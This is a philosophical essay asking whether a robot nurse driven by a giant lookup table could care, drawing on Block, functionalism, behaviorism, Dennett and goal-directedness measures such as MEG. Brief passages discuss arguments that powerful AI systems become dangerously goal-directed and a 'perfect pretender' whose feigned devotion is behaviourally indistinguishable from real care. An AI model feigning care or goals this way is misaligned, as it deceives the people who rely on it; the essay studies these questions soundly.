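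The robot's machinery would have carried out a list of cruelties as smoothly as it carries out this one. This doesn't settle the question, since kind and cruel people have the same kinds of neurons, and a defender could say that a cruel list would have made a different robot with different values. But a cruel Nora would have had different desires, and the defender still has to show that the robot has any desires.

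### Richness and the Martians

Block objects that his conversation machine's processing lacks "richness". He says little about what richness is, beyond suggesting that it may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. His objection does not rely on a theory of desires or reasons, or on who made the machine. In a footnote he writes that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary.

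Such a vague requirement raises the suspicion that "rich" means "like ours". Block tries to remove that suspicion with a story about Martians who behave just as humans do. The two species trade, contribute to each other's journals and enjoy each other's movies. Then their psychologists find that the two kinds of mind work quite differently, as if their designers had made different engineering decisions. For example, one designer might build a machine that draws inferences from English sentences by reasoning directly in English. Another might have the machine translate each sentence into an artificial language that displays its logical form, which simplifies the rules of inference but adds the work of translating. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent, and psychologism doesn't require him to deny it, because it rules out only some kinds of processing.

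By the same reasoning, a Martian nurse could care about Elsie. Functionalists can explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), they hold that a state's internal constitution doesn't matter. So if something in the Martian combines with her beliefs the way Nora's wish combines with Nora's beliefs, the Martian has that wish too.

It is harder to decide how much detail to write into the role. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson warn that a functionalism that requires too much inner similarity to humans could imply that beings with better internal processors than ours have no minds. They prefer a common-sense functionalism that requires only what people implicitly know about the mind, such as that beliefs develop out of earlier beliefs. The Martian nurse meets this requirement, but the robot does not. The requirement gives "richness" some content, although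 Block hopes that psychologism will encourage people who doubt functionalism.

### Kindness without thought

A nurse may reach for a crying child's hand before she has had time to think, much as the robot does. *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* (Arridge, 2025) discusses the more striking case of Margot, who took in strangers, worked with the resistance against the Nazis, and slept with a Gestapo officer to get information. She explained that people do such things "because you want to, because you got no choice", and many other rescuers also described acting spontaneously. If caring required deliberation, some of the people with the best claim to caring would not count as caring.

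Acting for a reason doesn't require deliberation, however. When someone at dinner asks for the salt, the request is a reason to pass it, and most people do so without deciding anything. Arridge also argues that some responses to reasons must happen without deliberation. Deliberating is itself something people do, so if they could respond to reasons only after deliberating, they would have to deliberate about how to deliberate, and so on without end. Arridge thinks spontaneity adds to the moral worth of an action, provided the agent is responding to the right reasons.

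Nora's habit differs from the robot's entry in its connection to the rest of her mind, not in how much thought precedes the action. If she had learned at supper that Elsie had burned her hand, she would probably reach for Elsie's shoulder instead, again without thinking, and the new belief would be part of the cause. The robot would also reach for the shoulder, but because of a separate entry in its table.

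Some human kindness fails the test. Arpaly remarks that merely "well-drilled" actions do not express courage, and much the same seems true of comfort. A nurse who says "You'll soon be on your feet again" to every patient, including those who are dying, is not responding to anything about the individual patient. She may care deeply about all of them, but the remark doesn't express that care. So the view implies that people sometimes act much as lookup tables do, which seems right.

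### If people turned out to be tables

It is also conceivable that humans process information exactly as Block's lookup-table machine does. Block isn't sure what he would say if this turned out to be true, and he doesn't think there is an obviously correct answer. He suggests that the word "intelligence" might refer to whatever kind of processing goes on in humans. If so, and if someone convinced him that humans work like his machine, he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent. He denies that this damages his argument. An atheist would likewise have to admit that if he were God, then God would exist, but this wouldn't require him to give up atheism.

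Block's position commits him to the empirical claim that humans are not like his machine, which he thinks both common sense and cognitive psychology support. If humans were like it, someone long ago would have had to record every remark a person was going to hear, along with a reply, and put them all in that person's brain.

In a footnote, Block also doubts that a word like "intelligence" could refer to just anything. Perhaps tigers could turn out to be automata, but hardly ideas. He thinks a machine that only searches a list falls below a similar minimum for intelligence. On this stricter view, if people were lookup tables, nobody would ever have been intelligent.

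The corresponding claim about caring is hard to accept because it implies that a discovery about the brain could show that no parent had ever cared about a child. Many people would sooner conclude that caring was simpler than they had thought. But they can say this without granting that the robot nurse cares. If "caring" refers to what goes on in people, and people are not tables, then the robot doesn't care.

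### Machines that simulate a person

The opposite worry is that psychologism will exclude too much. Near the end of his paper, Block describes several machines that do far more than look things up, and he doubts that these are intelligent either. One, built to imitate Nora, would start with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in her body and calculate how the particles would move in response to the light and sound reaching her. A simpler one would simulate her neurons using a theory of neurophysiology, and another would simulate her mind using a theory of psychology. Any of them could control a robot that did whatever Nora would do. Nobody would have to write an entry for the thunderstorm, and a machine that can simulate an hour may be able to simulate a decade with the same apparatus.

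Block says he lacks the space to argue properly that these machines are unintelligent, but he sketches part of an argument about the psychological one. This machine converts each input to the robot into a description, uses its theory to deduce what the person would do, and makes the robot do that. Block thinks it far from obvious that manipulating descriptions of someone's thinking is itself thinking. To strengthen the doubt, he replaces the computer with a tiny man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual of the person's psychology in that language. If someone asks the robot who its favorite philosopher is, the man deduces that the person would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, but he understands neither the question nor the answer. In Nora's case, he could make the robot kneel and comfort Elsie without knowing there was a child in the room.

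Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson consider a very similar setup and reach the opposite verdict. They imagine Tex, who knows no Chinese, sitting in a Dallas laboratory and following a book of instructions that amounts to a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman. He receives signals from a robot's eyes and ears by radio and sends back its responses. They call the resulting person Lin and say that she understands Chinese, although Tex does not. When the robot enters Kowloon, Lin may believe she is entering Kowloon even if Tex has never heard of the place. They also accept that a robot could have beliefs and desires if the whole population of China ran its brain by telephone, with each citizen doing the job of one neuron. They suggest that people resist this because the system is too big to see as a whole, just as a microbe moving through a human brain might conclude that nothing there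 was thinking.

Block concedes that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. In a footnote he accepts that some systems run by little people are intelligent, and says that the others fail because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. But the psychological simulation may not fail this test. The machine could store a single description of Nora's concern for Elsie and use it, along with descriptions of her beliefs, whenever it worked out what she would do. Deleting that one description would change how the robot responded to the thunder, the smoke and the tears of shame. So the simulation would have the common state that the table lacks. Block holds that its causal relations still do not mirror ours, but says he cannot defend the claim there.

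The functionalist argument against the robot nurse therefore gives no reason to exclude a simulation organized in this way, or to exclude Martians or Margot. It has the unwelcome implication that a nation of people making telephone calls could want Elsie to feel safe. Block avoids this implication, but he has no general account of what the excluded machines have in common, and he ends by doubting that they all share any interesting type of processing.

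Block may have one more reason to deny that a table cares than to deny that it is intelligent. He finds it even less obvious that manipulating descriptions of emotions amounts to having them. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson leave feeling out of their chapter, so their verdict on the telephone network applies to wanting Elsie to be safe but not to feeling sorry for her. Someone who thinks that caring requires feeling can accept all their arguments and still deny that the network cares. But that person could no longer object to the robot nurse because it works from a list, since the same objection would apply to a system without a list if it felt nothing.

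## The view that caring is a pattern in what a system would do

Some philosophers hold that caring is nothing more than a pattern in what someone does and would do. Nobody has looked inside Nora's head, but everyone who knows her is sure that she cares about Tom, because they have watched her give up her job, sit through the bad nights and quarrel with the hospital over his tablets. On this view, whether the robot nurse cares depends on the same kind of pattern, not on whether its machinery contains a wish.

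### Dispositions, stances and interpreters

The view goes back to philosophical behaviorism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from behaviorism as a program for psychologists. Schlosser associates it above all with Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle compares saying that a man boasted from vanity to saying that a window broke because the glass was brittle. A stone caused the break, and to call the glass brittle is to say that it would break under any such blow. Likewise, to say that the man boasted from vanity is to say that he does whatever he thinks will win admiration whenever he sees a chance, not that a pang of vanity caused the boast.

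If this is right, Nora's kindness to Elsie during the thunderstorm consisted in her kneeling and being someone who does what she thinks will help whenever she sees that a child is frightened. It was not an earlier event that caused her to kneel, as Davidson's account would have it. The robot fits the same description, provided that "what she thinks will help" can itself be spelled out as behavior, which Chisholm and Geach denied.

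Ryle also had a test for distinguishing intelligent practice, in which earlier performances modify later ones, from mere habit, in which each performance copies the one before. The nurse who tells every patient that they'll soon be on their feet fails this test. The robot passes it, because its table entries cover whole histories.

Michael Dummett reasoned similarly about language. In 1976 he wrote that if a Martian learned a human language, or an engineer built a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, people could credit either with knowing what the words mean, however strange its machinery. Block also accepts that Martians could be intelligent, but his psychologism allows him to deny that a particular Martian is intelligent after learning how it works. Dummett's remark leaves no room for a similar denial, but it concerns only knowledge of a language, and saying the same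 of love takes a further step.

Daniel Dennett's version of this view is based on prediction. His strategy, which he calls the intentional stance, is to assume that a system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior can be predicted reliably and extensively this way really has beliefs and desires. He argues that a system will be this predictable across many circumstances only if its internal states respond to those circumstances. In his view, those internal states make the pattern of behavior possible, but the pattern is what makes it true that the system has beliefs.

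Lewis described the interpreter's task using a man called Karl. Given every physical fact about Karl, what does he believe, what does he want and what do his words mean? The interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that make sense of what Karl does and that someone with his experiences could reasonably have. But those facts include facts about Karl's brain, and Lewis was a functionalist. He could find that devotion to Tom fits the robot nurse's behavior perfectly and still reject that interpretation because nothing in the robot plays the role of a wish.

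Eric Schwitzgebel holds that having an attitude means matching a stereotype closely enough. The stereotype of caring about Tom includes helping him, worrying about him, and thinking of him first when the phone rings at night. Schwitzgebel accepts in-between cases, where someone matches only part of a stereotype and it would be misleading to say either that they have the attitude or that they don't. If the robot feels nothing, it would be an in-between case, with every outward disposition and none of the inward ones.

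Some philosophers have applied these ideas to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that the models only pass on what people have written, as a photocopier does. They think this view is challenged by cases where a model makes up a name and uses it to refer to something new. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain this, and an interpretationist can attribute them to the model without supposing that it is conscious or even intelligent. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. Goldstein and Levinstein look for inner representations as well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that would give their words literal meaning.

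### Accepting that the table cares

Behaviorists can accept that the robot nurse cares. Block reports that some functionalists say something similar about a body run by a crowd of tiny people. They argue that if my best friend turned out to have such a body, I should not think any less of his mind, because inner differences that never affect actual or possible behavior don't matter. Block points out that this reply assumes that psychologism is false, so it cannot defend a theory against an argument for psychologism.

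McDermott gives an argument for attributing mental states to Block's table. He supposes that cognitive scientists may one day write a program that models a human mind. Some rules make programs faster without changing their output, for example by replacing a calculation with its answer when the inputs are known in advance. A program that multiplies 1, 2 or 3 by 7 can become the list 7, 14, 21. McDermott says rules like these could turn the model of a mind into Block's table automatically, without a team of writers. He concludes that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should grant them to the table, which would have the same intelligence and "just a shorter lifespan". He thinks people dismiss the table because they look at the simple procedure that searches it, when they should compare a person with the whole table.

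A functionalist can object that rules which preserve a program's output may destroy its organization. They may, for example, destroy any single state that causes what Nora does about thunder, smoke and shame.

The perfect pretender is a harder case for McDermott. Suppose one program models Nora, and another models a man who doesn't care about Tom but gives infinite weight to seeming exactly as devoted to him as she is. The two programs behave identically in every situation, so converting them to lookup tables would give the same table. By McDermott's principle, that table should both care about Tom, like the first program, and not care about him, like the second. He could say that the answer depends on which program the table came from, but then two identical tables could differ in whether they care because of their histories.

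Interpretationists who go by behavior alone avoid this contradiction. They can say that devotion is the simplest explanation of the table's behavior, so the table is devoted regardless of how it was made. But they then have to say that the living pretender is devoted too.

### Finding a fault in the table

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine is not intelligent, but he argues that this is because of its linguistic behavior. He concludes that the example supports some version of behaviorism. He also cites Wittgenstein for the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside". Wittgenstein imagined seeds that always grow into the kind of plant they came from, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. One could predict what would grow only by learning where the seed came from, not by opening it.

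Since the typed replies can match a person's, Ben-Yami needs some other difference in behavior. One candidate is that Block's machine types about a cat it has never fed or seen. This seems to be a defect in how the machine uses language, since using the word "cat" normally involves recognizing cats. The defect disappears when the table controls a body, because the robot nurse has eyes and hands and would let Tom's cat out in the morning if he had one.

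Another difference is that the robot stops when its table ends, on the last day of the tenth year, while Nora would have gone on. Yet if Nora had an illness that was certain to kill her after ten years, nobody would doubt that she cared in the meantime. A behaviorist will reply that she would have gone on if she had been well, but whether she would have depends on something inside her, as with Block's people who could talk forever.

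The remaining option is to appeal to what Armstrong called "behaviour proper" and say that Nora comforts Tom while the robot only makes sounds. Such descriptions are ordinary. Block notes in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that even saying someone threw something implies more than that an arm moved. But the circularity remains, so Ben-Yami's diagnosis is plausible for the machine that types and much less plausible for the robot.

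One can also exclude the lookup table by requiring a system to produce its behavior compactly. McDermott reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek wanted any program that takes the Turing test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. A list with an entry for every history compresses nothing. Under this kind of condition, the pattern in what a system would do still determines what it wants, but the system must also have a certain kind of internal structure.

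### The robot that wants to twitch

There is a more basic problem for anyone who reads desires off behavior, because some desire will fit any behavior at all. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for finding one. Take any system, however pointless its behavior, and write down its policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history. Then define a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each action *a* after each history *h*:

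U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system earns 1 at every step, and anything that acted differently would earn less, so the system maximizes U. Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. The same construction works equally well for Nora and for a nurse who leaves Tom lying on the floor.

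An observer who sees only one history unfold can always say that the agent preferred that history to the others, and so can describe any agent as maximizing utility. Shah argues that this does not empty John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of content. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will act as if maximizing expected utility. Most of its conditions concern gambles, and the observer's description involves none. Someone who already has probabilities and preferences can learn from the theorem how to act on them.

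Some people argue that a powerful AI system would avoid choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, so it would look like a utility maximizer and must therefore be dangerously bent on some goal. Shah answers that a system can look like a utility maximizer whatever it does. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the weaker claim that the pressure to avoid such choices moves systems toward having goals. That claim concerns what a system is likely to become, and does not help to decide whether a given system wants anything now.

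The recipe is more damaging for interpretationism. If wanting something is just acting in a way that fits some utility function, the twitching robot wants to twitch as truly as Nora wants Tom to get well. Nora's behavior also fits her own trivial function as well as it fits devotion, so we can't yet tell which of them describes what she really wants.

Dennett illustrates this problem with a lectern. One could say that it never moves because it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett's answer is that this description doesn't help anyone predict anything they couldn't already predict. The same answer works against Shah's U, since nobody can write it down without first knowing everything the robot will do. By contrast, the short sentence "She wants Tom to be comfortable" lets us predict what Nora will do with a pillow, a draft or a noisy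 neighbor she has never encountered before.

Lewis thought an interpreter should presume that people have reasonable desires. His example of an unreasonable desire is to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Most people born on other days who want to live behave in ways that fit this desire too. An interpreter should not attribute it to them, because it is a bizarre thing to want.

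### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). (This MacDermott is not the McDermott who defends the table.) A system has high MEG with respect to a utility function if assuming that it optimizes that function predicts its behavior much better than random guessing.

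In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees the cheese and moves one way or the other. The hypothesis is that it wants the cheese, so the utility function is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The next step is to say how a mouse with this goal would behave. Real mice make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it always succeeds. For each level of success, they take the most random behavior that achieves it, on the principle that a model should build in no more assumptions than it needs. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single choice this gives

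π\*(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / sum of exp(β × U(d′, s)) over every available action d′,

where π\*(d | s) is the predicted probability of action d in situation s. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more reliably. The score is then

MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is what the system actually does, n is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over all its decisions. E is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the system follows π, and "max" selects the level of competence that best predicts the system's actions. Random guessing would score log(1/n), so MEG measures the improvement over guessing.

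Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 8 times in 10. The best β is then log 2, about 0.69, because exp(β) is 2, exp(−β) is ½, and 2 / (2 + ½) is 0.8. The average log probability of the prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, which is −0.50. Guessing at random would give log ½, or −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Best β | Average log probability | MEG |
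|---|---|---|---|
| Always | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
| 8 times in 10 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 5 times in 10 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | minus infinite | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row looks odd because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. The cheese explains both mice's movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. A measure of caring would need this change, because otherwise somebody who reliably did Tom the greatest possible harm would score as well as Nora.

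They deal with triviality by restricting what the goals can be about. If utility functions could range over the system's own actions, any system that acts without randomness would get the maximum score, just as in Shah's recipe. So they measure goal-directedness toward other variables, such as where the cheese ends up. For the same reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text would not be very insightful. They also prove that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. A robot that twitches all day in a locked cellar therefore has no goal concerning Tom's health, which seems right. But a paralyzed sister who longs for his recovery and can do nothing about it would also score zero. This is the old objection to behaviorism, and it shows that MEG can't define caring, though it may still provide evidence of it.

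MacDermott and colleagues computed the score for agents in a 4 by 10 grid. The agent had to cross from the top left corner to the top right without going over a cliff, while a wind sometimes blew it toward the edge. An agent that moved at random 10 percent of the time scored 2.4 for the intended goal, and one that did so 50 percent of the time scored 0.20. The researchers then made the task easier by enlarging the target and tested an agent that played perfectly. Its score fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is trying. By the same reasoning, we would learn much less about a nurse from ten years with a healthy, cheerful patient than from ten years with Tom.

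### A table and a planner with the same score

MEG gives a table and a planner the same score if they behave identically. The formula contains the system's policy, the utility function and facts about the environment, but nothing about how the system chooses. One mouse might predict where each move would take it and pick the move that leads to cheese. Another might have a table with two entries, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right". Both mice always get the cheese and score 0.69. A robot nurse with a total table would also score as high toward Tom's welfare as Nora, if the scores could be calculated.

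Since the measure comes from Dennett's view, supporters of that view may not mind this result. They should worry more that the measure can give the same score to systems that behave differently. The formula averages only over situations that come up. If someone put the cheese at the top of the grid, the planning mouse would go up, while the two-entry mouse would have no instruction. But their scores are equal as long as the cheese stays on the left or right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that scoring systems after deliberate changes to their surroundings might separate true goals from spurious ones. This test would expose the two-entry mouse, just as changing the rules exposed the simple tic-tac-toe table, but a total table would pass it.

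Another of their theorems bears on valuing someone's welfare for its own sake. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG toward the nearer outcome is at least as high as its MEG toward the distant one. Suppose Tom's cousin Victor nurses him to get the house, and can get it only by keeping Tom well. Victor will then score at least as high for Tom's welfare as for the house. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as useful because an observer can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. But it also means that Victor could score high for Tom's welfare without caring about Tom at all.

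The obvious remedy is to look inside the system, though this has its own difficulties. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* ends with a plan to apply MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses simple abstract machines to illustrate the difference between behavior and mechanism. A machine whose every step is fixed can imitate one whose steps are not, so its behavior puts it in one class and its mechanism puts it in another. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish mechanisms that store goals from the mere appearance of goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* finds conceptual and technical problems both with probing internal states and with observing behavior, and concludes that nobody can measure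 goal-directedness objectively.

### Whether prediction is all that matters

Adam Shimi's 2020 post *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural* argued that whether a system has goals depends on how it behaves. Shimi was interested in the risks from AI, and so in what a system with goals would do. In the discussion that followed, Shimi compared this to anger. If a person would act in exactly the same way whether they were angry or only pretending, the difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict whether that person will punch them.

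Shimi was assuming complete knowledge of what the other person would do in every situation, and admitted that nobody could have it. Shimi agreed that in practice the only way to find out is to study how a system works inside. One critic replied that behavior and cognition are two ways of describing the same goals, and that the cognitive description might well be easier to break into parts. Another difficulty, which Shimi came to see as the real point of disagreement, is that one may have to think about a system's inner workings even to say which behavior matters. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi restated the position, arguing that people worry about goal-directed systems because of a range of things they might do, so a definition based on structure would still need to pick out structures that lead to that range.

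So if the robot nurse had only a partial table, both sides would advise Tom's family to find out how it works.

The two views disagree about a table with an entry for every possible situation. Suppose that in the ninth year Tom learns that the sister who nursed him was the robot all along. He has no reason to expect worse treatment tomorrow, so if prediction were all that mattered, the news should not upset him, but it probably would. A behaviorist could say that he is upset about his real sister, who has been somewhere else for nine years, or that he is mistaken and will get over it as the robot keeps looking after him. Someone who thinks that caring happens on the inside will say that Tom has understood his situation correctly.

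## Objections from the table's size and origin

Nobody could build a total table, and some philosophers and computer scientists think this greatly weakens Block's example. They grant that a table would have no intelligence or values, but think it tells us little about real machines, which have to work in some other way. Another objection is that somebody had to think of every kind thing the robot nurse does, so perhaps the kindness belongs to them, and a machine that had learned to be kind would be a different case.

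### Counting the entries

Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, admitting that the figure is arbitrary, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour-long test has room for perhaps 100 such sentences, so the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

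The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), reaches a smaller number. ("GLUT" stands for "giant lookup table".) He limits the conversation to twenty remarks of ten words each, and the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English. That makes 200 words with 850 possibilities for each:

850²⁰⁰ = 10^(200 × log₁₀ 850) ≈ 10^(200 × 2.9294) ≈ 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵.

This count covers both sides of the conversation. In the tree version of Block's machine, the writers choose one reply to each remark, so only the questioner's words increase the number of possible conversations. Ten remarks of ten words then give 850¹⁰⁰, or about 8.7 × 10²⁹², conversations. Storing them all would require every atom in the universe to hold about 10²¹³ entries.

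The robot nurse needs a far larger table. Suppose it has the coarse eyes described earlier, which deliver 100 black or white dots ten times a second. In ten years it would receive about 316 billion dots, which could form 2 to the power of 316 billion different sequences. That number has about 95 billion digits.

Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible, but he also suggests that it might be physically possible somewhere. If matter were infinitely divisible, any space could store unlimited information, and the tapes might fit into one the size of a human head. He argues that even if the laws of physics rule this out, the laws of human psychology do not, because limits on storage are physical. So nobody can save the neo-Turing Test conception by calling it a psychological law. This is a good defense of an argument about definitions, but it gives no reason to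 think that any actual machine resembles the table.

### Dennett's amendment

At a conference in 1978, Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing to build the objection about size into the definition of intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an "exponential explosion of search", in which every extra step multiplies the work. If each step multiplies the work by ten, three extra steps multiply it by a thousand. Dennett's amended definition was that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts such an explosion.

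The amendment can also be applied to caring. Under it, a system would care about Tom if it treated him as a devoted carer would in any situation, without needing resources that multiply with every extra hour of nursing. Nora would meet this condition, but the robot with the total table would not.

Block points out that anyone who accepts the amendment has already accepted psychologism, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. He then asks what "averts" means. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, a lookup table or some variant might last through a reasonable test and so count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not count as intelligent, since human thinking may also rely on methods that work only because the problems are small. Suppose Nora plans her errands by trying every possible order. Five errands have 120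 orders, but twenty have more than 2 × 10¹⁸. She would never finish planning the twenty, but nobody would conclude from this that she didn't care about Tom.

Block is right about people, but the numbers are evidence against his suggestion that a table could postpone the explosion, because ten short questions in Basic English are already too many for a total table. He mentions tricks that would save memory, and admits that they only delay the point at which the machine is so large that any addition would make it collapse into a black hole. But tricks that saved enough memory would have to produce nearly all of the replies, so the machine would hardly be a lookup table. A partial table with some tricks added could postpone the explosion, and might well fool people for an hour.

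Block also complains that the amendment is ad hoc, since it excludes one counterexample and leaves room for others. The machine that simulates Nora particle by particle may need no more apparatus for a decade than for an hour, so it might satisfy the amendment. Block doubts that it thinks, but functionalists who believe that a good enough simulation of a mind is a mind will not regard this machine as a counterexample.

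### What a compact program would need

Complexity theorists study how the resources a method needs grow with the length of the task. Going from 20 remarks to 40 multiplies those resources by four if they grow as the square of the length, and by about a million if they double with every remark.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), uses the lookup table to argue that this difference matters to debates about AI. He supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table of every such exchange would be enormous but finite, so no theorem about what computers cannot compute shows that a machine must fail the Turing test. A skeptic would have to claim that any program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that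 the table is "essentially the best one can do". Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving it. Language models are now strong evidence against it, at least for conversations of ordinary length. In the Finnish experiment, for example, a model with a fixed set of weights passed a test with no time limit.

Aaronson also discusses a reply to John Searle's Chinese room argument that appeals to complexity. In Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the story tempts people to imagine something as simple as a lookup table, whereas a program compact enough to exist would need representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning, and much else expected of a mind. Aaronson finds this reply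 "extremely interesting" but notes that it implies that, of two systems giving exactly the same answers, one would be conscious and the other not *because* one needs fewer resources. He is reluctant to take a position on that. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) is more dismissive of the table, arguing that it shows only that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum.

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile two attitudes. Most philosophers think passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence, yet if a machine did pass a full test, denying its intelligence would seem merely stubborn. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which one party questions another until the chance of a successful bluff is negligible. In an earlier summary of the argument, Shieber (2006) proposes asking for statistical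 rather than logical proof and making weak assumptions about what can be built.

The figures above show why this works against tables. If a table had one entry for every atom in the universe and the questioner chose ten remarks by picking words at random from Basic English, the chance that the table covered the conversation would be about 1 in 10²¹³. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) concludes that no memorizing machine can pass the Turing test.

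But real questioners do not pick words at random. Many conversations begin with "How are you?", and most of Tom's days involve soup, pillows and tablets. A partial table could cover a large share of such a life, so the statistical argument weakens as the questions become more predictable. It rules out a total table, but not a machine that has memorized the common cases and handles the rest badly. How much a real network can memorize is an empirical question.

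McDermott claims that a model of Nora's mind would keep its mental states when converted into a table. This conflicts with Dennett's amendment, which the model might satisfy but the table would not. So either the conversion destroys a mind or the amendment is wrong about what a mind requires.

### Whether compactness is a sign of caring

The physicist Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes to measure intelligence by how much a system can do for its size. The "intelligence density" of a system S is

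I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

Here N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can give to different inputs, and C(S) is the length, in bits, of the program and data that specify the system. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other.

For example, a system could multiply by storing the product of every pair of numbers, or by learning the method taught in school, which Choi estimates at about 800 bits for the basic multiplication table and the rules for carrying. Each stored product takes about as many bits as are needed to identify one pair of numbers, so the density of the stored list is roughly 1 divided by the number of entries.

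| Digits in each number | Pairs of numbers | Density of the stored list | Density of the school method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.083 |

As the numbers get longer, the list's density falls toward zero, while the method's density keeps growing because the same 800 bits cover more cases. Choi describes the list as memorizing and the method as knowing. He calculates that Block's machine, storing 100-word conversations in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. By his criterion, brains and language models count as knowing.

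A system's compactness is some evidence of how it works inside. A nurse with limited storage who can cope with endless new situations must be reusing something. Nora, for example, acts on the same wish whether Elsie hears thunder, smells smoke or feels ashamed of crying. A compact machine that treated Elsie as Nora does would probably also have states that contribute to many different actions. Functionalists objected to the table because it lacks such states.

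But these states need not include a wish for anyone's welfare. Victor, the perfect pretender, has an ordinary human brain and is as compact as Nora. Choi's measure also doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct. A program that always found the least comfortable way to arrange Tom's pillows could score as high as one that always found the most comfortable, and the two programs might differ only by a minus sign.

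A system's lack of compactness is not a sign of indifference. Choi notes that storing ready-made answers makes a system less compact but faster, as when a child memorizes the multiplication table instead of adding. Nora does something similar when, after comforting many children, she reaches for a frightened child's hand without thinking. This habit takes up extra room in her brain but doesn't make her care less. Compactness is evidence of general abilities, which caring may require, but people also use those abilities for cruelty and fraud.

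### Echoes of other people

Block calls both his machine and the two-way radio conduits for intelligence, and he compares the machine with Jones, who relays one grandmaster's moves to another. He concludes that a performance is a misleading sign of intelligence to the degree that it merely echoes another system's intelligence.

Kind words, too, can express the care of someone other than whoever delivers them. A dying mother might write letters for her daughter's next twenty birthdays and leave them with a lawyer to post. Each letter expresses the mother's love when the daughter opens it, even if the lawyer doesn't love her. The robot nurse's list differs from the letters because its programmers may have worked only for wages. They needed to know what Nora would do, but they didn't have to care about Tom. In that case, the only caring behind the robot's words is Nora's.

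Block holds that the table lacks intelligence because of how it processes inputs, not because of where its replies came from. He judges a table that arose by cosmic accident, and so echoes nobody, to be just as unintelligent. For him, the origin of the replies explains why the machine fools us.

### Follow-The-Improbability

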